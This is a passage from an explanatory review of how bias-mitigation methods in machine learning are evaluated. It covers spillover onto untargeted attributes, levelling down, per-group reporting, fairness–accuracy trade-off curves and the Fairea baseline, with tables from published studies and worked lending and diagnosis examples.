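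Equalized odds processing also changes decisions, but it had the least spillover of all the methods, probably because it picks which decisions to change at random within each group. Suppose it turns a share $a$ of men's approvals into refusals and a share $b$ of their refusals into approvals. A subgroup of men with selection rate $r$ then has a new selection rate of $(1-a)r + b(1-r)$. This multiplies the gap in selection rate between men of race A and men of race B by $1-a-b$, which has an absolute value of at most 1, so the race gap among men cannot grow. The same holds among women. The overall race gap can still grow, for example if the races contain different shares of men and women.

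### Correlation between the attributes

Spillover should also depend on how the attributes are related. If all men belonged to race A and all women to race B, closing the sex gap would also close the race gap. If most women belonged to the privileged race, giving women more loans would tend to widen the race gap. Chen and colleagues therefore expected less harm where people privileged on one attribute tend to be privileged on the other. They calculated the correlation between the two attributes in each dataset and compared it with the share of scenarios in which fairness on the untargeted attribute got worse.

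| Dataset | Correlation between attributes | Worse when targeting sex | Worse when targeting race or age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.101 | 44.7% | 56.8% |
| COMPAS | 0.068 | 40.9% | 33.3% |
| Mep15 | −0.015 | 74.2% | 64.4% |
| Mep16 | −0.016 | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Default | −0.069 | 84.1% | 76.5% |

Across the ten tasks, the rank correlation between these two quantities is −0.640, which is statistically significant at the 5% level and in the expected direction. But it is weak evidence, for several reasons:

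- The ten tasks come from only five datasets, and both tasks from a dataset have the same correlation between attributes. Averaging each pair leaves five data points with a rank correlation of −0.5, which is nowhere near significant ($p \approx 0.45$).
- The result depends heavily on Default. Without it, the rank correlation over the remaining eight tasks is −0.29.
- Mep15 and Mep16 have almost identical correlations between attributes, but the untargeted attribute got worse in an average of 69% of scenarios on one and 50% on the other.
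- No correlation between attributes was much above 0.1 in size, so sex and race (or age) were almost unrelated in every dataset. The study provides no evidence about closely related attributes, such as race and nationality.

In these experiments, mitigating bias on one attribute worsened it on another even though the two were nearly independent, so an evaluator cannot skip an attribute just because it is barely correlated with the targeted one.

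### Targeting both attributes at once

Chen and colleagues also applied the methods to both attributes together and measured the intersectional gap. They did this in one step because a second correction can undo the first. If a lender reweights its training data for sex and then calculates new weights for race, the new weights may no longer balance the sexes.

The table gives the share of 60 scenarios in which each method reduced the intersectional gap. It also gives the relative change in accuracy and F1 when the method targets one attribute and when it targets both. F1 is averaged over the favourable and unfavourable classes.

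| Method | Intersectional gap reduced | Accuracy, one | Accuracy, both | F1, one | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAAT | 98.3% | −0.1% | −0.4% | −1.0% | −2.9% |
| FairMask | 93.3% | −0.2% | −0.4% | +0.2% | −0.2% |
| Reweighting | 90.0% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −0.3% | +0.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | 85.0% | −1.7% | −1.6% | −2.8% | −2.1% |
| Prejudice remover | 75.0% | −0.4% | −1.6% | −3.4% | −10.4% |
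| Disparate impact remover | 68.3% | −0.5% | −0.9% | −2.0% | −3.6% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 61.7% | −1.3% | −0.6% | −4.6% | −2.2% |
| Fair-SMOTE | 56.7% | −5.4% | −5.4% | +1.8% | +1.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 36.7% | +0.3% | 0.0% | +1.3% | +0.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | 28.3% | −7.4% | −9.4% | +0.3% | −1.4% |
| Reject option classification | 6.7% | −6.7% | −6.1% | +1.3% | +1.7% |
| Average | | −2.1% | −2.4% | −0.8% | −1.7% |

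Reject option classification increased the intersectional gap in selection rates by an average of 10 points, even though it targeted both attributes, and the meta fair classifier increased it by 19. By contrast, reweighting, one of the simplest methods, reduced the gap in 90% of scenarios with almost no loss in accuracy or F1.

Targeting a second attribute hardly affected average accuracy, but it raised the average loss of F1 from 0.8% to 1.7% and the loss of MCC from 2.0% to 4.3%. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone does not adequately measure performance.

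Most of the doubling in average F1 loss comes from one method, the prejudice remover, whose loss tripled. Without it, the average loss rises from 0.6% to 0.9%, and four of the other ten methods had better F1 with two targets than with one.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that fairness goals for sex and race may conflict, so a law that requires both may be unrealistic. But the goals are compatible in principle, because a model with the same selection rate in every subgroup has no gap on any attribute. They conflict when a method corrects only one attribute, or when the user limits how much accuracy the model can lose.

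FairHOME, a later method introduced in *Diversity Drives Fairness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), supports this view. It works on a model that is already in use. For each applicant, it makes copies with every other combination of protected attributes, such as the same person as a man of race B, and runs the model on every version. The majority decision becomes the final one, so two applicants who differ only in sex and race always get the same decision.

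They then scored each attribute separately, in 156 scenarios across six datasets. Compared with the untreated model, FairHOME significantly improved fairness on single attributes in 120 scenarios and significantly worsened it in 3. FairMask, the strongest existing method in their comparison, significantly improved it in 107 and worsened it in 4. This is evidence that targeting attributes together can avoid most of the harm, but because both methods targeted all the attributes, it doesn't show that they are safe for attributes left out.

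### Newer methods and other kinds of data

The closest thing to a replication is a test in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025). It used the same five datasets, two more model types and seven methods, and measured the targeted and untargeted attributes separately. Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate, which both add synthetic people, increased the SPD and AOD gaps on the untargeted attribute by 93% to 111%, and the EOD gap by 50% and 38% respectively. Fair-SMOTE barely changed the SPD gap on the attribute it targeted. The other five methods changed the untargeted gaps by less than 4% on average.

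Two of those five are versions of the paper's own method, correlation tuning, which changes only the protected attribute in the training data. It records some privileged people with the favourable label as unprivileged, until group and label are uncorrelated. In the example of 1,000 past applicants, it would change the recorded sex of 100 men who repaid to female, making the repayment rate 40% for both sexes. Nobody's race or repayment label changes, so the race gap in the training data stays at about 10 points, whereas Fair-SMOTE would increase it to 21.

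The second version uses an optimizer to choose how many people to change. It reduced the targeted SPD, AOD and EOD gaps by 47%, 58% and 51%, and changed the untargeted ones by less than 0.5%. Correcting for sex therefore does little harm on race, but it also does little to reduce an existing race gap. With both attributes targeted, the two versions reduced the intersectional SPD gap by 50% and 39%, compared with 21% for FairMask. Their reductions in the EOD gap, 30% and 34%, were close to FairMask's 32%.

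The small average changes may hide larger ones on individual datasets. Xiao and colleagues average signed relative changes, so increases on some datasets can cancel decreases on others. This could be why FairMask's gaps for untargeted attributes hardly changed on average, although Chen and colleagues found a large worsening in 18.3% of scenarios. Relative changes can also make small differences look large, because a gap that grows from 2 percentage points to 4 has doubled. A paper should therefore report the change in percentage points for each dataset as well as the average.

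Spillover also occurs in image models. *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models* (2025) covers models that several organizations train together without pooling their data. In a task that detects smiles in photographs, mitigating gender bias cut the gender gap in selection rates by 18.9 points but widened the age gap by 3.3 points. Many people would accept that trade, but they need both numbers to decide. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports spillover in language models too, for attributes such as disability status.

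Targeting several attributes together does not always help either. *FairEnc* (2026) presents a method for models that detect the eye disease glaucoma from images and text, and tests it on every combination of race, gender, ethnicity and language. Targeting gender and ethnicity together worked better than targeting each alone, but targeting race and language together worked worse. Adding gender or ethnicity to race and language reduced the problem, and targeting all four gave good results on every attribute. Every combination used the same training settings, so better tuning might have changed the ranking.

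### Measure every recorded attribute

Evaluations that treat one attribute at a time are still common. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 mitigation methods on six tasks, each pairing a dataset with one attribute, such as Adult with sex or Adult with race. Each task's score comes from a separately trained model, so a method could score well on both Adult tasks without ever producing a model that is fair on both attributes.

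An evaluation should therefore measure the gap on every protected attribute recorded in the test data, before and after mitigation, whether or not the method targets it. This requires no extra training, because the evaluator only has to regroup the same predictions. Methods that target several attributes need this check too. COMPAS, for example, records age as well as sex and race, but Chen and colleagues' 2023 study used only sex and race, so a method that corrected both could have widened the age gap unnoticed.

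## Accuracy and each group's own outcome

An evaluation can report overall accuracy and a gap for every attribute but still omit each group's own outcome. Suppose a lender has 200 male and 200 female applicants, and half of each group would repay. Its model approves 80% of the men who would repay and 60% of the women who would, so the equal opportunity difference (EOD) is 20 percentage points. It also approves 20% of the men and 20% of the women who would default. The lender can close the gap by changing the approval cut-off for women, for men or for both.

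| | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | EOD | Accuracy | Loans to repayers | Loans to defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80% | 60% | 20 | 75% | 140 | 40 |
| Raise the women's rate | 80% | 80% | 0 | 75% | 160 | 60 |
| Lower the men's rate | 60% | 60% | 0 | 75% | 120 | 20 |
| Move both | 70% | 70% | 0 | 75% | 140 | 40 |

Accuracy stays the same because, in this example, half of the applicants near each cut-off would repay. A paper that reported only EOD and accuracy would show the same result for all three remedies. But in the third row, 20 men who would have repaid lose their loans and no woman gains one. Closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other is called levelling down.

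### Why mitigation methods level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, attribute levelling down to what fairness measures leave unspecified. EOD requires equal rates but does not set their level. A developer therefore usually picks the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and that model often lowers the better-off group's rate. If the better-off group is small, lowering its rate adds few errors to the total, so an accuracy-maximizing method tends to lower it.

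Levelling down also happens outside classification. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery so that each ad's audience would be closer to a target make-up. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the settlement's compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggest a safeguard, which is to require the platform to show an ad as many times as it would have without the fairness constraint. In the simulations, at least one group always benefited under this requirement.

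### Evidence from images and text

The first systematic evidence came from *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022). Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. The existing methods they tested, including oversampling, adversarial training and fairness penalties, narrowed the EOD gap but lowered accuracy for both sexes.

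They attribute this to large neural networks fitting their training images almost perfectly. Both groups then have nearly zero training errors, so a constraint that equalizes those errors has little to correct. The gap appears only on new images, because the model generalizes less well for one group. A method that makes the model less accurate overall can shrink that gap, because the group with higher accuracy has more to lose.

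Zietlow and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy for the worst-served group. In one test with 10,000 training images, their own method, which generates extra training images, raised accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% for the worse-served sex and from 89.4% to 89.6% overall, but widened the EOD gap from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Choosing between the models by EOD would have meant rejecting the one that was slightly more accurate for the worse-served sex.

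In *Fair Without Leveling Down*, Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023) looked for the same effect in images and text with several protected attributes at once. On CelebA, the best method's advantage over an untreated model on the worst-off subgroup fell from 26 points with one attribute to 3 with four. They attribute the drop to having fewer training examples in each subgroup.

They also show how differential fairness, the log-ratio of the highest subgroup rate to the lowest, can reward levelling down. Suppose one model has true positive rates of 50% and 60% for the worst-off and best-off subgroups, and another has 65% and 95%. The first scores 0.18 and the second 0.38, so the first looks fairer although it is worse for both subgroups. Something similar happened on CelebA. A method called FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-off subgroup and from 36% to 39%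 for the worst-off, while its differential fairness improved from 0.36 to 0.34. (That improvement is smaller than the variation between runs.)

Two features of this study weaken its conclusions. It counts a method as levelling down if either the best-off or the worst-off subgroup loses, which includes methods that help the worst-off at the expense of the best-off. And the new score it proposes, meant to combine level and gap, has a faulty formula. If $e_w$ and $e_b$ are the error rates of the worst-off and best-off subgroups, the score is

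$$\alpha\, e_w + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{e_b}{e_w},$$

where lower is better. The second term is largest when the subgroups are equal. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a model with a 10% error rate for everyone scores 0.55, and a model with error rates of 5% and 35% scores 0.25, so the score prefers the unequal and less accurate model. The published CelebA results roughly match this formula as printed. Publishing the two error rates is simpler and avoids the problem.

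### Tabular data: one group gains and the other loses

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with tabular data. They applied eight mitigation methods to 44 tasks, built from five datasets (Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a bank marketing dataset and a health survey) and four types of model. Of these tasks, 32 involve one protected attribute and 12 involve two. They ran each method 20 times per task and compared each group's selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate with those of the untreated model.

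The single-attribute tasks gave 256 combinations of method and task. The privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 52.0% of them and rose in 7.4%. The unprivileged group's selection rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%. True positive rates followed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum trade-off.

The methods differed in how often they had a large effect (again a Cliff's delta of at least 0.428). Across methods, the unprivileged group had a large increase in selection rate in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and in true positive rate in 21.9% to 87.5%. The privileged group had a large decrease in selection rate in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks, and in true positive rate in 25.0% to 62.5%.

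Unlike the spillover study, this study also gives the size of the changes. The table shows the average change in percentage points for seven of the methods. Before mitigation, the average selection rates were 48.9% for privileged groups and 34.8% for unprivileged groups, and the true positive rates were 70.4% and 60.5%, respectively.

| Method | Selection rate, privileged | Selection rate, unprivileged | True positive rate, privileged | True positive rate, unprivileged |
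|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| LTDD | −3.3 | +3.1 | −4.4 | +4.4 |
| Fair-SMOTE | −2.6 | +4.9 | −3.5 | +8.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| MAAT | −2.5 | +3.1 | −4.3 | +3.5 |
| Equalized odds processing | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |
| FairMask | −1.5 | +1.4 | −1.4 | +1.5 |

The eighth method, MirrorFair, cut the privileged group's rates by 1.5 and 1.8 points and significantly raised both of the unprivileged group's rates in 28 of the 32 tasks.

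"Zero-sum" describes the direction of these changes better than their size. Fair-SMOTE's gains are about twice its losses, while adversarial debiasing comes close to levelling down on selection rates. A percentage point represents more people in a large group than in a small one. Because Chen and colleagues count the two groups' changes separately, some individual tasks could involve levelling down.

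The unprivileged group's false positive rate also rose significantly in 60.9% of combinations. Chen and colleagues treat this as a benefit because more people receive the favourable outcome. This view is reasonable for a defendant whom the model labels low-risk, but less so for a borrower who then defaults.

Two attributes gave four subgroups, which the researchers ranked by how often their members had the favourable label. Across 84 combinations of method and task, the most privileged subgroup's selection rate fell in 41 and rose in 15, while the least privileged subgroup's rose in 57 and fell in 4. The second-ranked subgroup's rate rose in 23 and fell in 25.

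Chen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those in vision because their models still had an average training error of 9%. The fairness constraints could therefore redistribute training errors, and the changes carried over to new data. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation, but neither study tested it by varying only model capacity.

### Applying a method to the unprivileged group only

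If mitigation mainly helps the unprivileged group, a developer could apply it to that group and keep the original predictions for everyone else. Chen and colleagues tested this with MirrorFair, which trains one model on the original data and another on altered, counterfactual data, then combines their predictions. On the 32 single-attribute tasks, they compared applying MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group with applying it to everyone.

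- The privileged group's selection rate was significantly higher in 19 tasks and lower in 1.
- The unprivileged group's selection rate was about the same in 31 tasks.
- Accuracy was about the same in 28 tasks, better in 2 and worse in 2. Precision was worse in 6 and never better.
- The gap in selection rates was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in 1.

The restricted version is better for the privileged group and no worse for the other, but it gets a worse fairness score because the gap between the groups is wider. A benchmark that ranks by gap would therefore give the higher rank to the version that leaves the privileged group worse off without helping the other group.

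However, the trial does not show that fairness can be improved without trade-offs. The restricted version raised the overall selection rate by 3.3 points over the untreated model, compared with 2.3 for ordinary MirrorFair. The extra point means 100 more approvals per 10,000 applicants, which a lender may not be able to fund. The restricted version also uses a different procedure for each group, which raises the same legal problem as separate cut-offs, and it did not close the gap in selection rates. When the researchers lowered the unprivileged group's cut-off until the rates matched, accuracy was worse than MirrorFair's in 24 of the 32 tasks.

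### Levelling down in tabular models with many groups

Methods for tabular data can also level down. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) compared mitigation methods on four prediction tasks from US census surveys, using race, sex and their combinations. Group-specific thresholds that enforce equalized odds narrowed the gap across subgroups by 8.7 points, but overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-off subgroup both fell by 13.3 points.

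Part of that loss comes from measuring plain accuracy, which the untreated model maximized. The threshold method instead maximized balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate). The losses in balanced accuracy were smaller, at 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-off subgroup.

This is probably because equalized odds requires one pair of true and false positive rates that every group's scores can reach. The group whose scores are worst at separating repayers from defaulters sets the limit, and adding groups can lower that limit but never raise it. Chen and colleagues had only two groups in most of their tasks, which may explain why the same kind of method did less damage there.

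An auditor would rarely have recommended these thresholds anyway. When they narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, accuracy stayed within one point of the untreated model's in only 1.7% of cases. Tomar found no such harm from the methods that change the training data, beyond ordinary variation between runs.

### Whether equality is worth having for its own sake

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell object to what they call strict egalitarianism, the view that equality matters even when nobody benefits from it. Suppose a screening model detects 80% of cancers in men and 60% in women. Reducing the men's rate to 60% closes the gap, but it leaves 20 more of every 100 men with cancer undiagnosed and helps no women. They argue that developers should instead "level up" by improving the worse-off group's rate.

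One way to do this is to change what the method optimizes. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares two objectives in a mathematical model of a decision-maker who accepts or rejects people. An egalitarian objective, which penalizes the gap between groups, can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate. A Rawlsian objective, which penalizes the losses of the worst-off group, never lowers any group's acceptance rate.

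One reply to this objection is that relative position matters in some decisions. If a firm has 100 jobs to fill, every job that goes to a man is one that a woman does not get. Lowering the men's selection rate then helps women, as long as the firm still fills all the jobs. In the lender example, a lender that can make only 180 loans cannot raise the women's rate alone, because that would take 220, so it has to move both cut-offs.

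Maheshwari and colleagues suggest giving relative performance more weight where the law requires similar outcomes, or where errors harm every group about equally and no group is badly served. Where errors harm some groups more than others, they would give more weight to the worst-off group's own rate. Public opinion may also favour a relative view, although surveys are evidence of what people notice rather than of what is fair. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which people's fairness ratings depended on the difference in accuracy between two racial groups and hardly at all on how accurate the model was for either.

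The reply is strong for competitive decisions but weak for diagnosis, where detecting one person's cancer does not stop a doctor from detecting another's. Even in a competitive decision such as hiring, a gap between groups does not by itself show whether the firm filled the jobs or left them empty. Evaluating either side of the argument therefore requires each group's own rate.

### Performance measures to report beside accuracy

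Accuracy can also stay the same when a model's overall performance changes. In the lender example it is 75% in every row, but raising the women's rate gives 80% recall and 73% precision, while lowering the men's gives 60% recall and 86% precision. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.50 and 0.52.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, tested 17 methods on eight tasks with seven models, 50 times each. They computed 11 performance measures: accuracy, MCC, and precision, recall and F1 for the favourable class, for the unfavourable class and averaged over the two. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the 938 combinations, and the other measures fell in 42% to 66%.

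No single measure could replace the others. Of the 55 pairs of measures, only three had a consistent relationship across all 56 combinations of task and model. MCC rose and fell with class-averaged F1, and accuracy did the same with class-averaged precision. Recall on the favourable class moved in the opposite direction from recall on the unfavourable class, as expected when the classification cut-off changes.

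The choice of measure also affected how the methods ranked. A version of reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions, ranked 2nd of 17 on class-averaged recall but 11th on accuracy, so a paper could make it look excellent or mediocre by reporting only one of the two.

A sensible minimum is to report accuracy, precision and recall for the favourable class, and either MCC or class-averaged F1. Class-averaged F1 also shows losses such as the doubling of F1 loss when methods target two attributes. All of these measures rely on the recorded labels being correct, which is doubtful when the labels come from biased decisions.

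But overall measures cannot show a transfer between groups, no matter how many a paper reports. In the lender example, moving both cut-offs leaves the totals unchanged from the original model, at 140 loans to repayers and 40 to defaulters. Every overall measure computed from those counts stays the same, although 10 men who would repay no longer get loans and 10 women who would repay now do.

### When equal performance is the wrong target

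Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that a model's performance figures often should not be equal across groups. Even the best possible model, tested on representative data, usually performs differently across groups that differ in how common the outcome is or in other ways.

In one of their simulated settings, 50% of people in one group and 10% in the other have the label. Suppose the label is a disease and the model gives each patient a test score. In both groups, ill patients' scores average 1 and healthy patients' scores average −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so the test works equally well in both groups.

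A doctor who wants to minimize errors treats patients who are more likely ill than healthy. In group A, where half are ill, these are the patients with scores above 0. In group B, where illness is rare, a score of 0 is weak evidence of illness, and the best cut-off is about 1.1. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Group A, cut-off 0 | Group B, cut-off 1.1 | Group B, cut-off 0 |
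|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 84% | 46% | 84% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| Ill patients missed | 79 | 54 | 16 |
| Healthy patients treated | 79 | 16 | 143 |
| Total errors | 159 | 70 | 159 |

With the best cut-off for each group, EOD is 38 points, which looks like serious discrimination against group B. A cut-off of 0 for everyone satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it more than doubles the errors in group B, and most of the additional people treated are healthy.

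The shared cut-off would still be better for group B if missing an illness were more than about 3.3 times as harmful as treating a healthy person, because it avoids 38 misses and adds 127 needless treatments. But if misses were that harmful, group A's best cut-off would also fall, and the true positive rates would differ again.

Such differences are common in real data. In the California census records that Pfohl and colleagues used, 50% of White workers earned more than $50,000 a year, compared with 33% of Black and 20% of Hispanic workers. A model that predicts income as well as possible for each group therefore tends to have unequal true positive rates.

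The argument assumes that accurate prediction serves the groups' interests. This is plausible when a diagnosis leads to useful treatment, but much less so when a lender refuses loans because of low past incomes, which are partly a product of discrimination.

**Selectively sampled data.** The comparison can also mislead when some people are missing from the data. A bank, for example, knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 80% of people without the label in both groups, but only 50% of people with the label in one group and 25% in the other. People whose true chance of having the label is 50% then appear to have a chance of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. A model that fits these data perfectly will underestimate the chance for both groups, and more so for the second. Tests on the same data cannot reveal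 this, because the model's predictions match the records, so an evaluator has to know how people came to be in the dataset.

Besides the ordinary comparison, Pfohl and colleagues recommend comparing the model's performance on each group with its performance on a reweighted version of the whole test population. The weights make the population resemble the group on a chosen variable, such as the true labels, the input features or the model's scores. If the model performs about as well on both, that variable can account for the difference in performance. On the census data, the input features explained much of the difference in performance between racial groups when predicting income, but less when predicting who had public health insurance.

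An explained difference can still be harmful. If a model ignores group membership but performs poorly for people with certain features, reweighting by those features will explain its poor performance in a group where they are common. The reweighted comparison therefore supplements the groups' own figures but does not replace them.

### The columns to add

For each group, a report needs the number of people, how many of them have the favourable label, and the selection rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and accuracy before and after mitigation. The table shows these figures for the lender that closed its gap by lowering the men's rate.

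| | People | Would repay | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 100 | 50% → 30% | 80% → 60% | 20% → 0% | 80% → 80% |
| Women | 200 | 100 | 40% → 40% | 60% → 60% | 20% → 20% | 70% → 70% |

The women's row does not change, so a reader can see that the method only levelled down. The number of people who would repay matters because it determines the precision of the true positive rate. With 100 such people in each group, the 95% margin of error on each rate is 8 to 10 percentage points. The number also shows whether repayment is more common in one group, which could account for a gap.

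When there are several attributes, the same columns apply to each subgroup with enough people. The report should name the worst-off subgroup as well as give its accuracy, because it may not be the same subgroup before and after mitigation. Tomar found that the worst-off subgroup often changed even between reruns of the same untreated method, so the lowest accuracy can stay the same while the subgroup it belongs to changes. The table should also include the number of people whose group is unknown, which New York City already requires in published audits of automated hiring tools.

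## Comparing methods on fairness and accuracy together

Suppose a model is 85% accurate and has a 20-point gap between groups. Applying method P to it gives a model with 84% accuracy and a 12-point gap, and applying method Q gives one with 80% accuracy and a 6-point gap. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Neither P's model nor Q's dominates the other, because P's is more accurate and Q's has a smaller gap.

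The difference may also come from the settings rather than the methods. Most mitigation methods have a strength setting, such as the $\alpha$ in adversarial debiasing, and perhaps Q ran at a higher strength. To find out, an evaluator has to run both methods at several strengths and record the best accuracy each reaches at a given gap.

| Best accuracy | Gap of at most 12 points | Gap of at most 6 points |
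|---|---|---|
| Method P | 84% | 79% |
| Method Q | 82.5% | 80% |

P is better for a lender that accepts a 12-point gap, and Q is better for one that wants at most 6 points. The original pair of points could not show this, because other numbers in the two missing cells could have made one method better at both levels. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) treat this choice between settings as a central practical problem in reducing bias in language-processing systems.

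### Trade-off curves for several attributes

A trade-off curve shows the best accuracy a method reaches at each level of fairness. To draw one, the evaluator runs the method at many strengths, plots accuracy against the gap and keeps only the models that no other model dominates. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better on those two scores. If the curves cross, as they do for P and Q, the choice depends on the gap the user will accept.

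With several protected attributes, drawing one curve for each can mislead readers, because the best points on the curves may belong to different models. Suppose a method produces these three models.

| | Accuracy | Sex gap | Race gap | Worst attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 84% | 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Setting 2 | 84% | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| Setting 3 | 82% | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The curve for sex shows 84% accuracy at a gap of 4 points, and the curve for race shows 84% at 5 points. No single model achieves both results, although a reader would conclude from the curves that the method nearly closes both gaps at 84% accuracy. Setting 3 is the only one with moderate gaps on both attributes, but it appears on neither curve because setting 1 dominates it on accuracy and the sex gap, and setting 2 dominates it on accuracy and the race gap.

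A curve for the worst-attribute score avoids this problem because each point represents one model and accounts for both of its gaps. The curve doesn't show which attribute is worst, so the per-attribute charts are still useful if they show the same models and use the same symbol for a given setting in every chart.

The alternative is to plot accuracy and both fairness gaps in three dimensions, which gives a surface. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework* for two systems that detect glaucoma, one trained to be fair on gender and the other on race. They found that people could not reliably tell from the plot which system was better, and a fourth score would make such a plot impossible.

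Evaluators therefore summarize each surface with numbers, mainly hypervolume. The evaluator picks a reference point that is worse than every model on every score. Each model defines a box whose sides are its advantages over the reference point on each score, and the hypervolume is the space the boxes cover together, counting overlaps once.

Hypervolume comparisons depend on the reference point. With the worst possible reference (0% accuracy and gaps of 100 points), adding setting 3 to the other two settings raises the hypervolume by less than 1%. With a reference of 76% accuracy and gaps of 20 points, the increase is 71%. A paper that reports hypervolume should therefore state the reference point and use the same one for every method.

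Other summaries can disagree with hypervolume. In the glaucoma test, the gender-trained system had the higher hypervolume (0.76 against 0.73), but the race-trained system had the higher combined score (0.35 against 0.28). The combined score also depends on how many undominated models a system has and how evenly they are spread, so a system can raise it by producing more models instead of better ones. The last model listed for each system was 54% accurate, with an F1 of 0.70 and no fairness gaps. A model that diagnosed glaucoma in everyone would have the same scores, so the far end of a trade-off curve may be useless even though it counts towards the summary.

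### The Fairea baseline

Any model becomes fairer if some of its predictions are overwritten at random with the same label. A method can therefore look good on a curve without doing better than that. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses random overwriting as a baseline that a mitigation method should beat. It replaces a growing share of the original model's predictions, from 10% to 100%, with the majority label and records the accuracy and the gap at each step.

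For the model with 85% accuracy and a 20-point gap, suppose 76% of people have the majority label. If a share $m$ of the predictions is replaced at random, then on average

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-m) \times 85\% + m \times 76\%, \qquad \text{gap} = (1-m) \times 20 .$$

The gap shrinks because everyone whose prediction changes gets the same label, whatever their group. Replacing a random half of the predictions gives 80.5% accuracy and a 10-point gap. A method with the same gap and 80% accuracy would be worse than random replacement, although a paper could present it as halving the bias for a five-point loss of accuracy.

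The position of a method relative to the original model and this line puts it in one of five regions:

- **Win-win:** accuracy rises and the gap shrinks.
- **Good trade-off:** accuracy falls and the gap shrinks, but the method is above the line.
- **Poor trade-off:** accuracy falls and the gap shrinks, and the method is below the line.
- **Inverted trade-off:** accuracy rises and the gap grows.
- **Lose-lose:** accuracy falls and the gap grows.

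Fairea also scores a method's distance from the baseline. It draws a vertical and a horizontal line from the method's point to the baseline and takes the area of the resulting triangle. Method P, at 84% and 12 points, is 2.6 points of accuracy above the baseline and has an area of 7.5. Method Q, at 80% and 6 points, is 1.3 points above and has an area of 1.9. Doubling the distance quadruples the area, so the accuracy advantage is easier to interpret.

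Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods and rated 49% of the cases as poor. In 34% of cases the method lowered accuracy and increased bias, and in another 15% it was below the baseline. In 2022, Chen and colleagues used Fairea to evaluate 17 methods with three fairness metrics and five performance measures. On average, 25% of runs were lose-lose. Reweighting did best, with 77% of runs in the win-win or good regions. One version of calibrated equalized odds did worst, with 13% in those regions and 68% lose-lose.

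The 25% average is weaker evidence against the methods than it appears, because Chen and colleagues classified each training run separately. If accuracy and the gap vary independently, a method that changed nothing would land in the lose-lose region about a quarter of the time through random variation. The 68% is far above that rate.

How methods compare also depends on the fairness metric. Chen and colleagues included one version of reject option classification that targets SPD and another that targets AOD. Measured on accuracy and SPD, the SPD version was lose-lose in 1.3% of runs and the AOD version in 32.0%. Measured on accuracy and AOD, the SPD version was lose-lose in 22.6% of runs and the AOD version in 17.3%. A benchmark with only one fairness metric would therefore favour whichever method targets that metric.

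Random replacement shrinks every gap in selection rate by the same proportion, whether the gap is between sexes, races or subgroups. If the lender's baseline model has a sex gap of 10 points, a race gap of 20 and an intersectional gap of 30, replacing half of its predictions reduces these gaps to 5, 10 and 15 points. One set of replaced models can therefore serve as the baseline for every difference-based score.

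Replacing predictions with the majority label does not reduce the ratio between subgroup approval rates when that label is a refusal. For example, replacing half of the predictions changes approval rates of 60% and 30% to 30% and 15%. One rate is still twice the other, so differential fairness stays at 0.69.

Fairea also fails for the gap in error rates, because replacing predictions with the majority label can create a gap where there was none. In the first loan example, the lender had a 20% error rate for both men and women. Approving everyone, which is the majority label there, would raise the error rates to 40% for men and 50% for women. Chen and colleagues found the same problem and left this metric out of their Fairea results. They also left out measures that cover only one class, such as recall on the majority class, which improves as more predictions become the majority label.

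A method that beats the Fairea baseline is better than randomly overwriting a model's predictions, but it may still be much worse than another simple method.

### Group-specific thresholds as the reference

A more demanding baseline is the most accurate model available, trained without regard to fairness and then given a separate cut-off for each group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) argues that researchers often claimed to beat this method because of two errors in their comparisons.

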